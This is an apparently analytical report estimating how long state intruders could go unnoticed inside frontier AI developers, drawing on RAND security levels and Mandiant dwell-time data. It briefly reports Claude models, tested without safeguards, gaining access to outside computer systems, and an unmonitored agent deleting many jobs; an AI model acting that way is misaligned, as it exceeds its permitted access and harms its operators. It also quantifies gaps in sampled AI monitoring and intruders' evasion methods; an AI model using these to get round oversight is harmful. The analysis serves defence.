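Several controls also protect weights much better than they protect research. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems because its weights take up several terabytes. If the limit were 100 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 20 days and might set off an alarm at any point. Copying one gigabyte of code and notes, enough to hold a large amount of research, would take less than 15 minutes.

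Google DeepMind has set security targets instead of listing exclusions. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework bases its recommended security levels on a RAND scale, going up to level 4 of 5 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations do not show what attacks the company can resist today.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not say which attackers it can stop.

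### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out a scale of security levels. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
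| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible for a developer and would probably require help from national security agencies. If they are right, a state that makes one developer a top priority can expect to get in eventually, however much the company spends on its own.

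In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes the findings, saying that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reviewers without such access could have missed strong defences as easily as weak ones.

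But Anthropic's own exclusions suggest much the same level. The company aims to stop criminals but does not claim to stop states. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's level 3 partly covers, so "just below level 3" is a plausible description.

The levels are a poor guide to dwell time because they measure how well a company protects its weights, not how quickly it would notice an intruder. A company could protect its weights well while a spy read its researchers' email. A developer at level 3 that searched its network constantly might also have shorter intrusions than one at level 4 that did not.

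States also do not always use their full abilities. The Russian group that read Microsoft's email began by trying common passwords, which an amateur could do. Raising a company from level 2 to level 3 can therefore stop some state operations by blocking low-effort methods.

### What experts expect

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that even level 3 is well below what a developer needs to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks developers could do much more and should be required to. In Faisal's summary, both assess how easily a state could get in, but neither comments on whether one has.

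Other writers assume that espionage is under way or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American developers would leak their most important research breakthroughs to China within one or two years unless they greatly improved security. He was at least as worried about research secrets as about model weights.

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese intelligence routinely obtains research secrets from the leading American developer. Stealing the model weights takes a special effort, and an AI system that monitors network traffic notices the transfer. This part of the story fits the evidence from real intrusions, where a large, sudden theft is easier to notice than an intruder slowly reading files.

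In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from racing to build vastly more capable AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. A state would begin by gathering details about a rival's project through espionage, so their proposal depends on spies being able to see what is happening inside.

All three works infer espionage from the value of the secrets, the skill of the states that want them and the weakness of the companies' defences. None is based on a documented long intrusion into a developer. The inference is reasonable, since the same states have spent years in the networks of chipmakers and software companies whose secrets were probably worth less. But it is better support for the view that states are trying to get in than for any claim about how long they have stayed.

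The main counterargument is that rivals would gain little from espionage because they can learn so much without it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They were discussing attempts to stop models from spreading, but their point also applies to stealing secrets.

Anthropic's own list of ways its work helps competitors gives this argument some support. According to a summary of the list by the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, others train models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own development, and Anthropic's internal research spreads to other companies.

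These routes give a rival much less information about a developer's unreleased work than an intrusion would. A competitor can learn from a model's answers only after getting access to the model, whereas an intruder can read about a failed experiment on the day it fails. The value of long-term espionage therefore depends largely on how far a developer's internal work is ahead of what outsiders can see.

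### How developers differ from the companies in the incident data

Mandiant investigated more cases in high technology than in any other sector in 2025, about 70 of 412 (17%). Its figures therefore include companies somewhat like AI developers, with valuable code, cloud services and skilled engineers. The 17% is a share of Mandiant's caseload and does not measure the chance that any one technology company has an intruder.

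Developers probably have some advantages over the typical company in the data. They can afford large security teams. They can also use their own models to examine alerts, and CISA's tests suggest this would help. Huxiu reports that OpenAI used one of its models to analyse the hidden recorder and help identify a suspect.

AI developers also have unusual weaknesses. Their staff and computing capacity are growing quickly, and each new employee, supplier or data centre adds something to monitor. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

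During the same 11 months, a wrongly applied setting switched off those platforms' filters that block help with biological weapons, along with the records that would have shown what the filters had missed. This was a mistake and involved no intruder, but it is a worrying sign for detection because one of the best-funded developers did not notice for most of a year that an important control and its logs had stopped working. Anthropic says the discovery makes other undiscovered gaps more likely.

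Developers may also attract more skilled intruders than most technology companies do. A developer can spend money on monitoring, but a state can assign its most careful group to a target it values highly. It is therefore unclear whether intruders would stay longer at developers or at other technology companies.

### Controls on people and controls on AI models

Many recent security measures at AI developers are meant to control the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, responds to incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during tests, gained access to outside computer systems. Measures that contain a model do not necessarily stop spies from breaking into the developer's network.

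Anthropic also checks samples of its models' internal activity for misbehaviour. The blogger at ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors examine all traffic of some kinds but 0.2% or less of others. These checks would not detect an intruder who reads email and never uses a model. They might detect one who uses a stolen account to instruct the company's AI agents, but not reliably. If Anthropic examined a random 0.2% of exchanges, it would have an 18% chance of examining at least one of an intruder's 100.

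In one incident, AI agents outside this monitoring ran on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic had no monitoring record to show what the agent had intended. A spy who took control of such agents would avoid causing such damage.

Measures against human spies have focused on offices and staff. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. These measures make it harder to recruit an employee or plant a recorder, but they do little to stop someone who enters the network through a flaw in a firewall.

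Anthropic's goal of having "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development is the plan most relevant to dwell time. According to thezvi, the company intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This could shorten intrusions considerably if the logs also cover edge devices and virtual-machine systems, where long-staying intruders have often hidden. In August, thezvi judged that Anthropic was not close to completing the full set of safeguards, which includes this plan.

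Leading developers also agreed in 2026, under a White House accord, to bring in outside auditors. If auditors only confirm that controls exist, they could approve a network that already has an intruder inside. Searching edge devices and old backups for signs of intrusion, or staging a secret break-in and timing the response, would produce the first independent evidence of how quickly a frontier developer notices an intruder.

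## How long a rival could keep watching an AI developer

No frontier developer has published the result of such a test, so an estimate has to start from intrusions at other companies and adjust for how AI developers differ. The range given here is illustrative and combines evidence with guesses. It covers only cases where a state has already got in, not how often that happens.

### From 122 days to a range

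This estimate starts from 122 days, the median time that intruders went undetected in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The true median is probably longer because that figure excludes intrusions that nobody found, but we can only guess how much longer.

A state would probably also assign better operators to a frontier developer than to an average target. The BRICKSTORM intruders show what such operators can do at technology companies. They stayed for 393 days on average, 3.2 times the espionage median. Part of that gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, so this evidence justifies multiplying the median by about three at most.

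Intruders who enter through a supplier could also stay longer, because the developer cannot search the supplier's network. But among all 2025 intrusions with a known entry route, Mandiant traced only 5% to a third party, and it does not report whether those lasted longer.

Other factors, such as a strong security team, would shorten the stay. The best evidence that such a team helps is that Microsoft discovered Midnight Blizzard after 43 to 52 days, about 40% of the median stay. But that was one intrusion, and the same group read HPE's email for about seven months.

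Government warnings can end an intrusion that the victim would otherwise have missed, though they may come late. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median dwell time rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Mandiant's 2018 report attributed the rise to national police forces, which had begun notifying more victims and had uncovered old intrusions, many of them still active. Warnings can therefore raise the median even while they shorten individual intrusions, so the published figures cannot be used to measure how much time they save.

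A developer can also hunt for intruders without waiting for an alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends doing this routinely but gives no figure for its effect. Suppose a developer searches its network every 90 days, so that a 393-day stay includes at least four searches. If each search has a 50% chance of finding the intruder, about 6% of intruders will get past four searches. If the chance is 20%, about 41% will. This calculation underestimates how many intruders escape because it treats the searches as independent. If one search misses an intruder because it skips certain devices, the next will probably miss the intruder for the same reason.

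The evidence on AI-assisted monitoring is thinner still. Mandiant calls AI a "force multiplier" for defenders but doesn't measure its effect on dwell time. Intruders can also use a victim's own AI tools. In one case Mandiant investigated, a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to help find access tokens for code-sharing services. Employees of AI developers presumably have such tools on most of their machines.

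The table combines these adjustments into three cases. Its last step uses the lognormal model, in which some intruders get caught quickly and others stay for years.

| Step | Short case | Middle case | Long case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for detected espionage | 122 days | 122 days | 122 days | Mandiant's 2025 cases |
| Better operators and access through suppliers | × 1 | × 2 | × 3 | BRICKSTORM for the highest value; otherwise a guess |
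| Security team, warnings, hunting and AI | × 0.4 | × 0.5 | × 1 | Microsoft for the lowest value; otherwise a guess |
| Adjusted median for detected intrusions | 49 days | 122 days | 366 days | Product of the rows above |
| Share that nobody ever finds | 10% | 20% | 30% | Guess |
| Median for all intrusions | About 60 days | About 200 days | About 860 days | Lognormal model with a spread of 1.5 |

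The typical spy inside a frontier developer might therefore go unnoticed for between two months and more than two years. In the middle case, the effects of better operators and better defences cancel out, and the increase from 122 to 200 days comes entirely from intruders whom nobody finds.

The share of intruders a developer misses matters as much as the speed of detection. If the developer in the short case missed 40% of its intruders instead of 10%, the median for all its intruders would be about 210 days, slightly longer than in the middle case. The developer might not realise this, because the median for the intruders it caught would still be 49 days.

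### Reading mail, copying code and taking weights

The range covers an intruder's presence anywhere in the network. What the intruder can do unnoticed in that time depends on the material they target.

An intruder reading mail, chat and documents can be very hard to detect. In early 2017, Mandiant investigated an Iranian group, APT35, that had broken into an energy company. The group took accounts it controlled, gave them permission to read hundreds of mailboxes, and read the messages through the company's ordinary webmail. It needed no further malware, and its activity blended in with employees' activity.

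Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM intruders also hid their internet addresses by using several commercial VPN services and probably a network of hijacked home and small-office routers. The researchers therefore advise companies to check key employees' mailbox records for sessions that jump between addresses in unusual places, going back a year if the records last that long.

Copying code is somewhat easier to detect than reading email. Employees read email all day but seldom have reason to download many repositories, and each download can leave a record of the account and the time. A careful intruder can reduce the risk by taking only what the stolen account's owner might need. Stolen code can also help an intruder stay longer, because it may contain passwords and keys. Mandiant found that intruders had searched stolen repositories for both in several 2025 incidents.

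Copying model weights is even easier to detect because the files are so large. Suppose that copying them takes 20 days and carries a 5% risk of discovery each day. The developer would then have a 64% chance of noticing before the copy was complete. An intruder who only read mail would face a risk of about 11% over the same 20 days, using the daily risk that gives a median stay of 122 days.

A spy who has read a company's email unnoticed for a year may therefore still fail to steal the weights. But the long stay helps, because the spy can learn where the weights are and how the company monitors them, and leave the theft until last. Discovery can't undo the theft once the weights have been copied, but it would probably end the spy's access, so a state that wants to keep watching the research has a reason not to try stealing them.

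A rival can train its own model on the answers of a developer's model, which is called distillation, without access to the developer's network. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude. When requests to Fable 5 look like part of such an attempt, a weaker model answers them instead.

### What an intruder would have seen in 2026

Anthropic's release dates help show what an intruder could gain from stays of different lengths. Suppose, purely as an example, that Anthropic had discovered an intruder on 9 November 2026, the day *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced both models. The last column uses the middle case above to estimate the share of intrusions that would go unnoticed for at least that long.

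| Length of stay | First day inside | Some of the releases during the stay | Share still unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 October 2026 | Claude Duet and Fable 5.2 | 86% |
| 122 days | 10 July 2026 | Also, probably, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | 60% |
| 393 days | 12 October 2025 | Also Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June | 37% |
| 1,000 days | 13 February 2024 | Also everything Anthropic released in the two years before Mythos Preview | 26% |

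The share still unnoticed after 393 days would be 17% in the short case and 64% in the long one.

An intruder who got in 30 days before the release would have been there for the final preparations. Anthropic says that in tests before the release, the new models designed three working electronic devices and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The intruder could have read such results before competitors heard of them. The intruder would also have been there for the launch on 21 October of Claude Duet, an agent that acts without waiting for instructions. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) lists that launch among its other stories.

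Fable 5 launched on 9 June, the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A 122-day stay would have begun a month later and would probably have covered most of the work that turned Fable 5.1 into Fable 5.2. Anthropic had also made Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 available by 6 October.

The 393-day stay would have included a much more sensitive period. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, reports that the company had spent several weeks using the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. For many that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that keeps the details secret but lets the company prove later that it knew them. An intruder who could read those details would have gained ways into many other organisations,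 so during those weeks one security team's files might have been worth more to a state than a year of ordinary research mail.

During the same stay, the intruders would also have been in the network for a dispute over exports. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5 because of a US government export-control directive. Executives' messages about the directive could have shown a rival state how American officials thought about controlling such models.

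An intruder who stayed for 1,000 days would have spent 784 of them in the network before the Mythos announcement. That is long enough to follow an idea from an early experiment to a finished product, and to see which competing ideas the company dropped.

These windows cover only what an intruder could have watched as it happened. Someone who got in on 10 October could also have read old messages about the April announcement, if employees had kept them. The main advantage of the longer stay is that a rival who learns of a new model in March can react before the public hears of it in April. A longer stay also lets an intruder copy some material before it is deleted. Anthropic keeps customers' exchanges with its Mythos-class models for 30 days and then deletes almost all of them, so an intruder who wanted a year of them would have to be there for most of the year.

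### Losing access and getting it back

A state that loses access can try again, so one intrusion is a poor measure of how much it sees over several years. Suppose it alternates between having access, for an average of E[T] days, and being locked out, for an average of G days. Over a long period, the share of time it can watch is:

E[T] / (E[T] + G)

The formula uses the mean stay because total time watched is the sum of all the stays, and a few very long ones can contribute most of it. The two models with a median of 122 days have means of 176 and 376 days. If regaining access takes 180 days, the rival would be watching about 49% of the time under the first model (176 ÷ 356) and about 68% under the second (376 ÷ 556).

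The table adds a developer whose intruders stay for only 50 days on average, close to the length of Midnight Blizzard's stay at Microsoft.

| Time to regain access (G) | Mean stay of 50 days | Mean stay of 176 days | Mean stay of 376 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 85% | 93% |
| 90 days | 36% | 66% | 81% |
| 180 days | 22% | 49% | 68% |
| 365 days | 12% | 33% | 51% |
| 540 days | 8% | 25% | 41% |

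The time intruders spend locked out between stays matters about as much as the length of each stay. If intruders stay for 176 days on average and take six months to return, they are watching the developer 49% of the time. The developer could cut that to 33% either by making them take a year to return or by halving the average stay to 88 days.

There is little data on G, the time between intrusions. The closest data covers customers of a monitoring service run by FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. Mandiant's M-Trends 2018 reports that 49% of customers that had suffered a significant attack suffered another successful one within a year. If the risk was the same every day, the average wait was about 540 days. In the Asia-Pacific region the share was 91%, which implies an average wait of about 150 days.

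Neither figure measures G exactly, because both count attacks by anyone and FireEye's definition of a significant attack includes targeted phishing emails. A single group would probably have taken longer to regain real access. A narrower figure counts only significant attempts by the original intruders or a group with similar motives. Within 19 months, 56% of FireEye customers that had earlier hired Mandiant to investigate a break-in had faced such an attempt. At a constant rate, that implies an average wait of about 700 days, and some of those attempts may have failed.

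A state that badly wanted to watch a frontier developer would probably return much faster than the average attacker in these figures. The BRICKSTORM intruders, for example, kept spare copies of their backdoor. In a post introducing its 2026 edition, Mandiant writes that the backdoor "routinely survives standard remediation efforts". If the company misses a spare, G is zero and the state keeps watching without a break, even if the company has recorded a clean-up date.

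Mandiant also estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Installing updates promptly therefore cannot reliably keep out a group with access to new flaws. AI could shorten G further by making repeated attempts easier, or lengthen it by helping defenders find the flaws first.

The formula covers only intrusions that eventually end. Suppose 20% of intruders escape detection and stay indefinitely. A state that got in up to three times would then have a 49% chance of gaining permanent access, after which it would be watching 100% of the time.

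A rival interested in the whole field could also spread its effort across several companies. If it could watch each of three developers 49% of the time, and those periods were unrelated, it would have access to at least one of them 87% of the time. In practice the periods would probably overlap more than unrelated ones would, because a flaw in a widely used gateway could give the rival access to all three networks at once, until an update removed it.

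### Whether developers are too unlike other companies

Law firms, chipmakers and federal agencies may be a poor guide to frontier developers, which have more money, newer systems and good reason to expect spies. Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. Mandiant found in its 2018 report that financial companies faced more significant attacks than any other industry, but ranked only ninth of 16 for repeated successful ones. Mandiant thought these companies had become more rigorous over time, and developers could do the same.

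But technology companies, the closest match to AI developers, ranked second for significant attacks and first for the number of different groups that attacked them. The failures that let spies stay for years, such as leaving gateways unmonitored and trusting suppliers too much, also occur at wealthy companies.

The range already allows for a developer much better than average. To fall below its lower end of 60 days, a developer would have to find skilled state intruders faster than Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard, miss fewer than 10% of them, or both. That is possible, but no developer has published evidence of it. Rapid growth and more skilled intruders could equally make stays longer, so the objection supports a wide range more than a lower one.

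### Whether being inside means understanding

To benefit from access to a developer's network, a rival has to find the important material among millions of messages and files, get it out, and hand it to people who can use it. The share of time the rival is watching the developer is therefore an upper limit on how much it learns.

Finding the material probably takes less time than a typical espionage stay. Mandiant's own testers usually reach their objectives in 5 to 7 days, according to the 2024 edition of Mandiant's report. But testers normally look for a specific target, such as a database of personal records, while a spy may not know which of a hundred experiments matters. If a spy learned nothing useful in the first 30 days of every stay, and stays were 180 days apart, the share of time the spy spends watching usefully would fall from 49% to 42% for a mean stay of 176 days, and from 68%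 to 63% for a mean stay of 376 days. The actual loss would probably be smaller after the first intrusion, because the spy would already know the company.

Employees tell one another which results are surprising and which projects to abandon, so an intruder can find their messages a better guide to the research than the code.

AI makes the rest of the sorting cheap. A gigabyte of plain text is roughly 250 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, reading it all once would cost about $2,000. To avoid sending stolen files to Anthropic, a spy could run an open-weight model on private computers. That model would make mistakes, but it would only need to pick out the few hundred documents that a human expert should read.

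Using the material is the hardest part, and the objection is strongest here. Stolen information can be useful in some settings. The APT35 intruders took data about organisations in the Middle East that later suffered destructive attacks, though Mandiant does not show that the stolen data made those attacks possible. But training a frontier model also takes large numbers of advanced chips and engineers who know how to run them. A rival without these could not carry out most of the training plans it read. It could still use reports of failed experiments immediately, because it would only have to avoid repeating the experiments.
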